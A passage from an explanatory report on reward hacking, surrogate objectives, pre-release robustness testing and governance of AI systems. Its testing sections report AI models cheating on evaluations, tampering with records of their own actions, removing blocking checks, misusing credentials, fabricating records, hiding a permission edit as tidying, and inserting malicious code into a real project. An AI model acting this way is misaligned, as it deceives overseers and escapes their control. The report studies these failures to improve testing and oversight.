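They looked for such loopholes in a real reward model by searching for strings that it scored unusually highly. The best string they found was so improbable that a language model producing it 1 per cent of the time would have had a divergence of more than 13, with only a tiny rise in average score. This is reassuring about that reward model, although a different search might have found a better string.

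One repair is to cap the surrogate score of each answer. If no answer can score more than 10, giving a bizarre answer 1 per cent of the time adds at most about 0.1 to the average. Capping the credit for a high average instead would not fix the problem, because a policy can get nearly all of that credit from rare, extreme errors and reduce its penalty by behaving like the reference policy the rest of the time.

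Another repair is to change the penalty. The last column of the table uses the chi-squared divergence,

*χ*² = Σ (*π*(*x*) − *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*))² / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

which grows very large when a policy favours something the reference policy almost never does. As long as the variance is finite, the average score cannot rise by more than its standard deviation under the reference policy multiplied by √*χ*². Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, whose definition of reward hacking starts from a surrogate that correlates with the true reward, proposed penalising √*χ*². They apply it to how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

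Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this with worst-case optimisation. Their set contains every reward that has a correlation of *r* with the surrogate under the reference policy. Put both rewards on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then *r* times the surrogate plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Nobody knows what the remainder is, so the method assumes the one that would hurt the policy most. For a policy with an average surrogate score of *m*, the guaranteed improvement in true reward is

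*r* *m* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *m*²)

A policy with *m* = 1 and *χ*² = 2 is at least 0.46 better than the reference policy if *r* is 0.9, but could be 0.52 worse if *r* is 0.4. Whether it is a safe improvement or a serious risk therefore depends on *r*, a correlation with something that nobody can observe directly.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose *r*. They tried several values in each of five simulated tasks and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing blood glucose. The guarantee also fails if the policy does anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation contains no information about such actions. Some policies trained with the earlier penalty still did this, partly because the program that estimated their divergence was undertrained.

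In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one and broadly similar true rewards. To make it less cautious, Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the set of possible rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as vehicle speed and the distance between cars. That version did best when the true reward had this form, but did worse when the true reward depended on features absent from training, such as commuting time.

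### Treating the surrogate as evidence

The methods so far take the set of plausible objectives or the reference policy as given. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the system works out the plausible objectives itself. It treats the score its designers wrote as evidence about what they want, taking into account the situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

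The reasoning uses Bayes' rule. Let *w̃* be the score that the designers wrote and *w* a candidate for the true objective. The system assumes that designers tend to write scores that lead to good behaviour in the situations they planned for. It therefore calculates

P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w̃* | *w*) × P(*w*)

where P(*w̃* | *w*) is higher when behaviour that follows *w̃* in those situations would do well by *w*. The system then acts cautiously across the candidates that remain likely, for example by using worst-case optimisation.

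Suppose a delivery firm designed its route score in summer, and its software later finds an icy short cut that would save 10 minutes. The added risk from ice might be as bad as a delay of 0, 5 or 50 minutes. None of the summer routes had ice, so the designers would have written the same score whichever figure was right, and the score is no evidence for any of them. Taking the short cut could therefore mean a net saving of 10 or 5 minutes or a net loss of 40, and a cautious system would avoid it. The summer routes did include many turns across traffic, so if the designers had cared much about those, they would probably have noticed the bad routes and changed the score. They didn't change it, which is evidence that the score is roughly right about turns.

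This reduces the need to anticipate every exception, but the system must still be able to represent what matters. If the map does not distinguish icy roads from wet ones, the software cannot be uncertain about how much ice matters. The method also assumes that the designers were competent in the situations they planned for. If they never looked at the crash reports, their omission of turns is weak evidence, and the software will be too confident.

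### Limiting side effects and revising the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies for a robot that sacrifices whatever its surrogate omits. One is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If those stay fixed, and the surrogate values the other attributes correctly in the current circumstances, the surrogate will rise only when true utility rises.

In the earlier example, a school has 100 hours of lessons, of which *a* go to tested subjects and *b* to everything else, and the true value is √*a* + √*b*. If the school starts with 9 hours of each and leaves the rest idle, a rule that protects the other subjects lets it raise tested subjects to 91 hours. The true value rises from 6 to 12.5, compared with 10 if the school maximises tested hours without the rule. But if the school starts with 20 hours of tested subjects and 80 of everything else, it has no idle hours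 to use, and the rule prevents any change. The true value stays at 13.4, below the best possible value of 14.1.

It is harder to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably. A broad penalty also discourages useful changes.

The other remedy is to keep revising the surrogate. At regular intervals, the human looks at the current state and can stop the robot, leave its surrogate alone or replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the human can ensure improvement by scoring the attributes that currently bring the greatest benefit for the resources they use. In the school that spends 20 hours on tested subjects and 80 on everything else, the head teacher should therefore reward tested subjects until the split is 50 hours each, and then stop.

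This works only if the checks are frequent enough. If the head checks again after 40 hours have moved, tested subjects have 60 hours and the true value is 14.1, close to the maximum. If 70 hours have moved, tested subjects have 90 hours and the true value is 12.6, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this as a limit on how far the robot can change the world between checks.

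They also assume that the robot reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so improves a scored one. The robot must also not interfere with the human's ability to change its score. Some agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test tried to alter records of their own actions, which suggests that developers cannot assume this condition will hold.

Either remedy alone can leave the system short of the best result. Combining them can reach it, if the human scores only the most and least valuable attributes at the margin and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose a school gives three subjects 70, 20 and 10 hours, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of those hours. The robot first trades hours between the largest and smallest subjects, which gives 40, 20 and 40, then between the 20 and one of the 40s, which gives 30, 30 and 40, and so on towards equal shares. The surrogate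 never counts more than two subjects at a time. However, the human has to know at every step which subjects are most and least valuable at the margin and how to weigh them against each other. A surrogate was supposed to make much of that knowledge unnecessary.

### Limiting the system's discretion

Designers may not know whether a system will pursue their objective. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who can limit how many decisions an AI system makes in a particular direction and what information it uses. The paper calculates the best case, in which the system shares the designer's goals and the data are as helpful as possible, and the worst case, in which the system wants the opposite and the data help it do harm. The frontier is the set of best-case and worst-case outcomes for which no other policy improves one without worsening the other.

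In one of their examples, a treatment would help 40 of 90 patients and harm the other 50, but the hospital cannot tell which patients are which. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. If the hospital tells the system to treat exactly 40 patients and gives it unlimited information, the best case is +40 and the worst is −40. If the number is 20, the best case is +20 and the worst is −20. Lowering the number therefore reduces the possible benefit as much as the possible harm. A limit does at least prevent the system from treating all 50 patients it could harm.

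Limiting the system's information can improve the odds. Suppose the hospital chooses data that lets the system identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not any group with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. If the hospital sets the number at 15, then in the best case all 15 benefit, for a total of +15. In the worst case, 5 benefit and 10 suffer harm, for a total of −5. The hospital now risks one point for every three it might gain.

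| Policy | Best case | Worst case | Value with 5/8 weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 40, with unlimited information | 40 | −40 | −10 |
| Treat 15, with limited information | 15 | −5 | 2.5 |

A cautious hospital that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 would reject the system if information had to be unlimited, but would use it with the limits. Fudenberg and Liang prove that these limits are the best for that weight.

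The best limits generally treat evidence of benefit and evidence of harm differently. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should give the system strong evidence of benefit but may need to restrict evidence of harm, because a hostile system could use it to choose patients to harm. When the treatment is likely to help, the reverse applies. The designer should also rely on the system first where the decision is closest to even. In one example, the treatment helps 44 per cent of younger adults, 70 per cent of middle-aged patients and 10 per cent of the oldest. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it should stop using the system for the oldest first, then the middle-aged and finally the young.

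These limits deprive some patients of help that a well-behaved system could have given them. Withholding allergy records, for instance, would stop a hostile system from targeting patients with allergies, but would also stop a helpful one from protecting them. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can find or construct data with exactly the right limits, which may be impossible if the same test result reveals both benefit and harm. They also model a single round of decisions by a system that is either completely helpful or completely hostile. A system with an imperfect surrogate usually falls somewhere in between, a case they leave for future work.

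### The case for a cap

Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimisation itself. Their argument begins with three reasons why training never produces exactly the behaviour that its objective calls for:

- Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly.
- Estimation error arises because developers train the model on a limited set of examples that differs from the situations it will meet in use.
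- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best version of the model.

The total shortfall is the sum of the three errors. None can be negative, so the total is zero only if each error is zero. Estimation error is the most troubling because it changes what training rewards. For example, a program may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, because most of its training photographs showed insects on leaves. It then does well on those photographs but poorly at the intended objective, recognising insects.

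Maier and colleagues conclude that, because the objective is only a surrogate, the system's behaviour will inevitably differ from what its developers want, and nobody can know in advance at what point more optimisation will start to do harm. They also argue that passing this point could be irreversible, because a capable system might resist correction. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimise beyond a certain point.

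Each measure deliberately increases one of the three errors. Stopping early increases optimisation error, and using a smaller model increases approximation error. This is a reasonable trade if the surrogate is a poor guide at high scores, because the added error keeps the system from following a bad objective too closely.

One objection is that nobody can know where to put the cap without knowing where the breaking point is. Early stopping and a safety margin both have to be set relative to that point, and Maier and colleagues do not say how to set either. A cap might come too late to prevent harm, or so early that the system is of little use. Marklund and colleagues, who proved that some limited amount of optimisation can be better than none, also warn that limiting capability limits the value a system can produce.

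Even a low cap on optimisation may not be safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two surrogates in a small numerical example where the average true reward starts at about 0.31. With one surrogate, optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls back to 0.40, so a well-placed cap would more than double the starting value. With the other, any amount of optimisation lowers the true reward. The largest amount by which the surrogate overstates or understates true reward is 0.9 in both cases, so a developer could not tell from the size of the worst error which case applied. Marklund and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because it allows the designer to choose both a suitable surrogate and a suitable amount of optimisation.

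The objection is weaker if a cap does not have to sit just below the breaking point. Suppose another round of training would add 1 unit of value if the system stays below that point, and lose 1,000 units if it crosses it. The round is worthwhile only if the chance of crossing is below about 1 in 1,000. A developer can apply this rule without knowing where the breaking point is, but needs a believable estimate of that chance. For a narrow system, repeated measurements of true value can provide one. For a general-purpose system that might resist correction, the most important evidence would come only after the developer had gone too far, so the estimate would rest mostly on judgement. This uncertainty favours stopping earlier when the possible harm is irreversible, but it does not produce a number that everyone would accept.

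## What can robustness testing show before release?

Before release, testers may want to know how often a system will fail in ordinary use, whether it works under rare conditions, or whether a persistent search can find inputs that make it fail. Each question requires a different way of choosing test cases.

| Method | How testers choose cases | What a failure shows | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
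| Random sampling | At random from expected use | Roughly how common such failures are | The failure rate in similar use is probably below a known limit |
| Stress scenarios | By hand, from rare or severe conditions | The system can fail in that condition | The system coped with the conditions on the list |
| Adaptive search | By using earlier results to look for failures | The system can fail, and roughly where it is weak | A search with this much effort found nothing |

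### Random sampling and the rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of situations, and testers draw *n* situations at random and independently. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would give a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

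(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate at about 0.1 per cent. A system that makes a million decisions a day could therefore fail up to 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

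The rule requires independent tests. If a delivery firm tests its routing software on 30 routes, with 100 nearly identical days for each, it has 3,000 results but only about 30 independent ones, so the limit is about 10 per cent.

Testing conditions must also match the conditions of use. Suppose the software chooses a dangerous route half the time when roads are icy and never otherwise. If the firm tests it in autumn, when one route in 1,000 is icy, the software has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. In winter, when one route in 10 is icy, it will fail 5 per cent of the time, which is 50 times the limit. More generally, if no condition is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the limit is 3*k*/*n*. If a condition that arises in use never arises in testing, the tests give no limit.

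Optimisation can also make a rare condition common, which is why Ma and Zhao's audits test the options that a search selects. Suppose a map error makes one possible route in 10,000 look like the fastest when it is dangerous. A random test of 3,000 routes has a 74 per cent chance of missing all such routes, but a solver that compares 100,000 routes will almost certainly choose one. People can seek out rare conditions too, as J.P. Morgan's subsidiary did with its unusual electricity bids.

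OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies to forecast how common they would be after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

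The error came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as the tools the model could use, so a larger sample would not have fixed it. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It was more useful when rates changed substantially, which is when developers most need a forecast.

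### Stress scenarios

If a dangerous condition arises once in a million decisions, random sampling is a slow way to find out how a system handles it. Testers can create the condition instead, but the number of failures then depends on which scenarios they chose, so it does not measure how often the system would fail in use.

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave. They examined 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7, about as often as chance would. The prompts could still reveal serious faults, but they were a poor guide to how common those faults would be.

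Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes testing a system in many simulated runs, each with a randomly drawn environment and set of values. The environment can include rare events and hostile opponents, and the values determine how good or bad the outcome is. Testers then calculate the average value of the outcomes, how often the system broke a rule, and the tail risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. A system is admissible if its rate of rule-breaking and its tail risk are below limits that the responsible institution has set. The institution prefers the admissible system with the highest average value.

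Suppose a delivery firm compares two routing programs. Program A has an average value of 10, breaks the cap on drivers' shifts in 3 per cent of runs, and has a tail risk (the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of runs) of 60. Program B has an average value of 8, breaks the cap in 0.5 per cent of runs, and has a tail risk of 20. If the firm allows violations in at most 1 per cent of runs and a tail risk of at most 30, it must choose B, although A is better on average.

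This makes the trade-off explicit, but the result depends on the probabilities testers assign in the simulation. Suppose they give pedestrians' values only a 1 per cent chance of being drawn, and by those values the program always causes a loss of 100. If the other runs in the worst 5 per cent each lose 10, the tail risk is 28 and the program passes, even though pedestrians would consider every run a disaster. Duffey accepts that setting the limits is a value judgement. Choosing how much weight to give each group's values is also a value judgement.

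### Adaptive search

A tester who has found one failure can look for others nearby. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, automate this with a predictor, a second model that estimates how likely the system is to fail from each starting situation. They first train the predictor on the failures of a similar system, then repeat these steps:

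1. With probability *ε*, draw a situation at random from ordinary use. Otherwise, keep drawing until the predictor puts the chance of failure above a threshold, such as 50 per cent.
2. Run the system in that situation and record whether it fails.
3. After every 5,000 tests, retrain the predictor on the results.

They tried this on three simulated tasks: a group chase, a walk over rough ground, and a task in which several agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. They measured the predictor by its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it separates failures from successes. Over 150,000 tests, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.59 on the landmark task, but only from 0.08 to 0.16 on the chase and from 0.18 to 0.27 on the walk.

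The random tests in step 1 matter because the predictor may be wrong about where the failures are. On the chase, the final score was 0.127 with no random tests, 0.156 with 20 per cent random tests and 0.149 with 50 per cent. Without random tests, the search tends to return to kinds of failure the predictor already recognises.

Yang and colleagues note that with some random tests, the search will eventually cover every kind of failure, but this may take a long time. If 20 per cent of 150,000 tests are random, then by the rule of three, a kind of failure that the predictor never flags could still affect one situation in 10,000 without appearing in any of those 30,000 random tests.

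The raw results greatly exaggerate how often the system fails, because the search looks for failures. Testers can correct for this by weighting each result by how common its situation is in ordinary use, divided by how common it is in the tests. Suppose the predictor flags 1 per cent of ordinary situations, and 20 per cent of tests are drawn at random from ordinary use while the rest are drawn from flagged situations. Flagged situations are then about 80 times as common in the tests as in use, and unflagged ones are one-fifth as common. If 1,000 tests produce 100 failures in flagged situations and one in an unflagged situation, the raw failure rate is 10.1 per cent and the corrected rate is 0.6 per cent. The corrected rate is very uncertain because the single unflagged failure accounts for four-fifths of it.

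With few tests available, Yang and colleagues blended three existing predictors instead of retraining one. After 10,000 tests on the landmark task, the blend scored 0.54, compared with 0.21 for retraining. But they had trained one of the three predictors on the system they were testing, which gave the blend an unusual advantage.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. In these audits, AI agents with a large computing budget look for bad behaviour. The auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often these failures occur in use.

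### When the test becomes a target

A test becomes a second surrogate when developers train a system on it, or keep revising the system until it passes. Suppose a system has 1,000 separate faults, each causing a failure in one situation in 100,000. Its overall failure rate is 1 per cent, so a random test of 3,000 situations produces about 30 failures. The developer fixes those faults and reruns the same test, and the system passes every case. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but about 970 faults remain and the true rate is 0.97 per cent. A fresh sample of 3,000 situations would produce about 29 failures.

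Manheim gives an example from British schools. Researchers found the Year 1 Phonics Check useful for identifying children at risk of reading difficulties. Officials soon used it to grade teachers and schools instead, and it added almost nothing to schools' existing assessments.

An AI system can also learn to optimise for the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of the testing organisation Apollo Research reports that models look for the grading program during tests and reason about "what the grader wants". He attributes this to training as well as testing, since models now reason about how their training rewards them. A model that behaves well may therefore have learned either the behaviour that developers want or how to work out what a test requires. Tests of ability have a similar weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations,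 then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models in one British government study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, which can inflate their scores.

### Models that recognise tests

Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising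 tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of 3,000 tests, only 120 are informative, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. This limit also assumes that the 120 tests are typical of real use. AISI's figure does not establish that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting differently.

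The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

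OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use. One test measured whether models heeded warnings they came across while working. According to Infobae, all six did worse in this test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often during the test.

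The models seem to have been guessing what the test was for. They succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they guessed correctly that they should respect warnings. When they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded in only 23 per cent, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its success rate rose sharply when it was told the right purpose and fell sharply when it was told the wrong one. This may also explain peralice's result, as the added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. The match between OpenAI's tests and real use was only approximate, and six models are a small sample.

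Developers could measure how much awareness of being tested changes each new model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about whether newer Claude models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

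Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that although a failure in a test shows what a model can do, models may fail more often in tests than in real use.

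More realistic tests should help. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use. But OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that even a simulation built from real conversations is a test, and that newer models may recognise a test setting that convinced earlier ones.

### Identical outputs, different goals

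A model can pass a test for the wrong reason even if it doesn't detect that it is being tested. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which a system was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level. The trained system appeared to be seeking the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, it still ran to the end of the level. Tests with the coin in its usual place could not have shown whether the system was seeking the coin or the end of the level.

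Agarwal proves a general version of this. Any test that finishes in a reasonable time covers only a finite number of inputs. If the kind of model is flexible enough, then for any such set of inputs there are two systems that give the same outputs on the whole set, but only one of them behaves acceptably elsewhere. A tester who sees only those outputs must give both systems the same verdict. Like Cross and colleagues' theorem about surrogates, the proof shows that the bad system exists, not that training is likely to produce it. It also doesn't contradict the rule of three, because that rule gives only a probable limit on failures in similar conditions.

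Agarwal also makes the stronger claim that two systems could give identical outputs on every possible input and still differ in whether they are aligned. The evidence for this is unconvincing because it mostly concerns systems that agree on their training data and differ elsewhere. If two systems matched on every input, they would do the same thing in every situation, whatever their internal goals. Those goals could matter again if developers retrained the systems, because the same training might change each system differently.

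Evidence from inside a system could help to distinguish goals that produce the same behaviour in tests. For a complete solution, Agarwal asks for a way of reading a network's internals that meets two conditions. It must give the same result when the network's parts are rearranged without changing what it computes, and different results for an aligned system and one that is not. Agarwal considers the first condition achievable and the second much harder to meet.

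Partial readings of a model's internal activity can still be useful. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file, then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that a tool for translating the model's internal activity into words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The action itself was consistent with either tidying or concealment, but the internal evidence favoured concealment.

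Hobbhahn reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. Training records also help, as when OpenAI discovered that it had rewarded cheating. But a reading of a model's internal state is also a surrogate. If developers trained a model until its readings looked innocent, they might change the readings without improving the model's behaviour.

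### Keeping a test informative

Manheim discusses several ways to stop people from gaming a measure, four of which also apply to AI tests.

| Method | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a measure they do not know | It can seem unfair, and people who do not understand the goal lose motivation |
| Randomisation | Exploiting any one part of the measure pays less | Rewards follow the true goal less closely, and luck affects the result |
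| Diversification | Things that would otherwise count for nothing receive some weight | The measure becomes more complex, and each part needs its own protection against gaming |
| Criteria fixed afterwards | Evaluators can ignore or punish gaming that they discover | Feedback comes late, and evaluators may abuse their discretion |

Keeping test cases secret prevents developers from training a system on them, but this protection weakens as people learn from the results. If a tester keeps 10,000 secret cases and draws 1,000 at random for each release, about 88 per cent will have been used at least once after 20 releases. Manheim also warns that secrecy works less well when people can guess the measure. A model may be able to guess what a test is for without having seen any of its cases, so secrecy does little to prevent it from recognising the test.

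Randomising a test can make its result depend on luck. A system that fails in 1 per cent of cases has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 100 cases in a random test, so two equally safe systems can easily get different results. A larger test reduces this problem but reveals more of the possible cases. Manheim suggests combining methods, for example by measuring several known things and weighting them at random.

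Using several measures works best when they have different weaknesses. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat in every test. Similarly, adding 50 simulated scenarios achieves little if a model recognises all of them as simulations. A developer would probably learn more by adding records of real use or readings of the model's internal activity, because these are likely to go wrong in different ways.

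Choosing criteria afterwards lets testers respond to tricks they did not foresee. To limit abuse, Manheim recommends leaving only part of the measure open, such as the weights, and giving the decision to someone who is not directly involved. People have less reason to game a measure if they know that evaluators may then discard it. AI systems may respond by tampering with the evidence, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do, so testers who choose criteria afterwards need records that the system cannot change.

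## What can governance correct that testing cannot?

Suppose testers find that a delivery firm's software picks dangerous routes on icy mornings. The finding protects nobody until someone withdraws the software or changes the score it optimises. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had a warning and let the test continue. Testing also cannot settle who should decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable.

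Governance gives people the power to act on such findings and to answer such questions. Five powers matter most:

- setting the objective, including the constraints that the system must respect;
- seeing results, which requires access to records of what the system did and whom it affected;
- contesting decisions before someone who can overturn them;
- revising the objective when it turns out to be wrong or out of date;
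- stopping the system, temporarily or for good.

Different people may hold these powers, and some may belong to nobody. A safety manager might read every crash report but have no authority to change the score. A driver might be able to refuse a route but never find out why the software keeps proposing it.

A power is binding if its holder can use it without the consent of the organisation that runs the system, as a court can. It is voluntary if the organisation granted it and can take it back.

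*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes making the components of an AI system compete for computing resources, so that a component loses more by behaving badly than by behaving well. Chai concludes that even then, good design can at most make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, and that people must still define the structure, set its rules and monitor the result.

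### Which failures each power addresses

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, who may have different aims or know things that the principal does not. LaCroix argues that an AI system can fail the people it is meant to serve along three axes:

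- On the objectives axis, the formula that the system optimises differs from what people want.
- On the information axis, people cannot observe, understand or verify what the system does.
- On the principals axis, the system serves some people at the expense of others whose interests should also count.

LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have been. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the software sends more officers to them. This is a failure of the objective. The residents cannot inspect the data or the model, which is a failure of information. They also had no part in choosing the objective, although they bear most of the consequences. Predicting arrests more accurately would not solve any of these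 problems.

The five powers fit these axes roughly as follows.

| Power | Failure it can correct | Main axis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The score omits something important or serves only the people who chose it | Objectives and principals |
| Seeing results | Only the developer knows how the system behaves | Information |
| Contesting decisions | The system harms people who had no say in its design | Principals |
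| Revising the objective | People discover an omission, or conditions change | Objectives |
| Stopping the system | Harm continues while people look for the cause | Any of the three |

An improvement on one axis can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. If the delivery firm invites residents and drivers to help set its score, the score will represent more interests, but the firm will have to fit more into one formula. Some philosophers have suggested that a system counts as aligned if everyone accepts the procedure for choosing its objective. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can still produce an inaccurate surrogate, and that people may still be unable to check what the system does with that surrogate.

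LaCroix also claims that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is when its objective is sufficiently complex, because anyone who could measure the misalignment could use that measure to build a better surrogate. This goes too far, because partial checks are possible. Survival takes too long to measure in many early drug trials, but it can still reveal that a faster measure was wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues had no complete measure of patients' needs, yet they showed that a score based on spending understated Black patients' needs. Such checks make the power to see results valuable.

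### Keeping the objective open to revision

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the main danger is closure, the point at which a statement of values stops changing in response to what it governs. The argument combines three older philosophical problems. Records of what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. A capable AI system also changes the world in which its designers specified its values.

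Consent is an example of the last of these. Developers might require an AI assistant to get a user's approval before it does anything important. When they write the rule, approval is good evidence that the user wants the action. Later, users grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still obeys the rule, but the rule no longer protects what the developers cared about.

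Spizzirri contends that the usual remedies undermine one another. For example, designers can avoid forcing values onto one scale by giving the system several objectives. But the system must eventually weigh them to choose a single action, and data about people's choices cannot establish the right weights. The meaning of each objective may also have changed by then.

Developers already revise their systems by collecting new preferences, rewriting principles and retraining. Spizzirri agrees with this direction but says it merely "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Between updates, the system still optimises a fixed target. Spizzirri wants systems whose values develop continuously through their dealings with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build them.

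The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a fixed target does little damage if the people in charge replace it before the world or the system has changed much. Spizzirri concedes that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable, and that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools that do a limited job under outside supervision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about regular checks also supports the objection. The argument for openness is most persuasive for systems that can do great harm between revisions.

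Spizzirri also underrates a drawback of continuous revision, which is that a regulator can enforce a written rule only if it stays the same long enough for someone to break it. A cap on drivers' hours protects drivers partly because a depot manager cannot relax it in a busy week. Governance therefore needs to specify who can revise a rule, what procedure they must follow and what standard of evidence they must meet.

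### Cancer drugs approved on a surrogate

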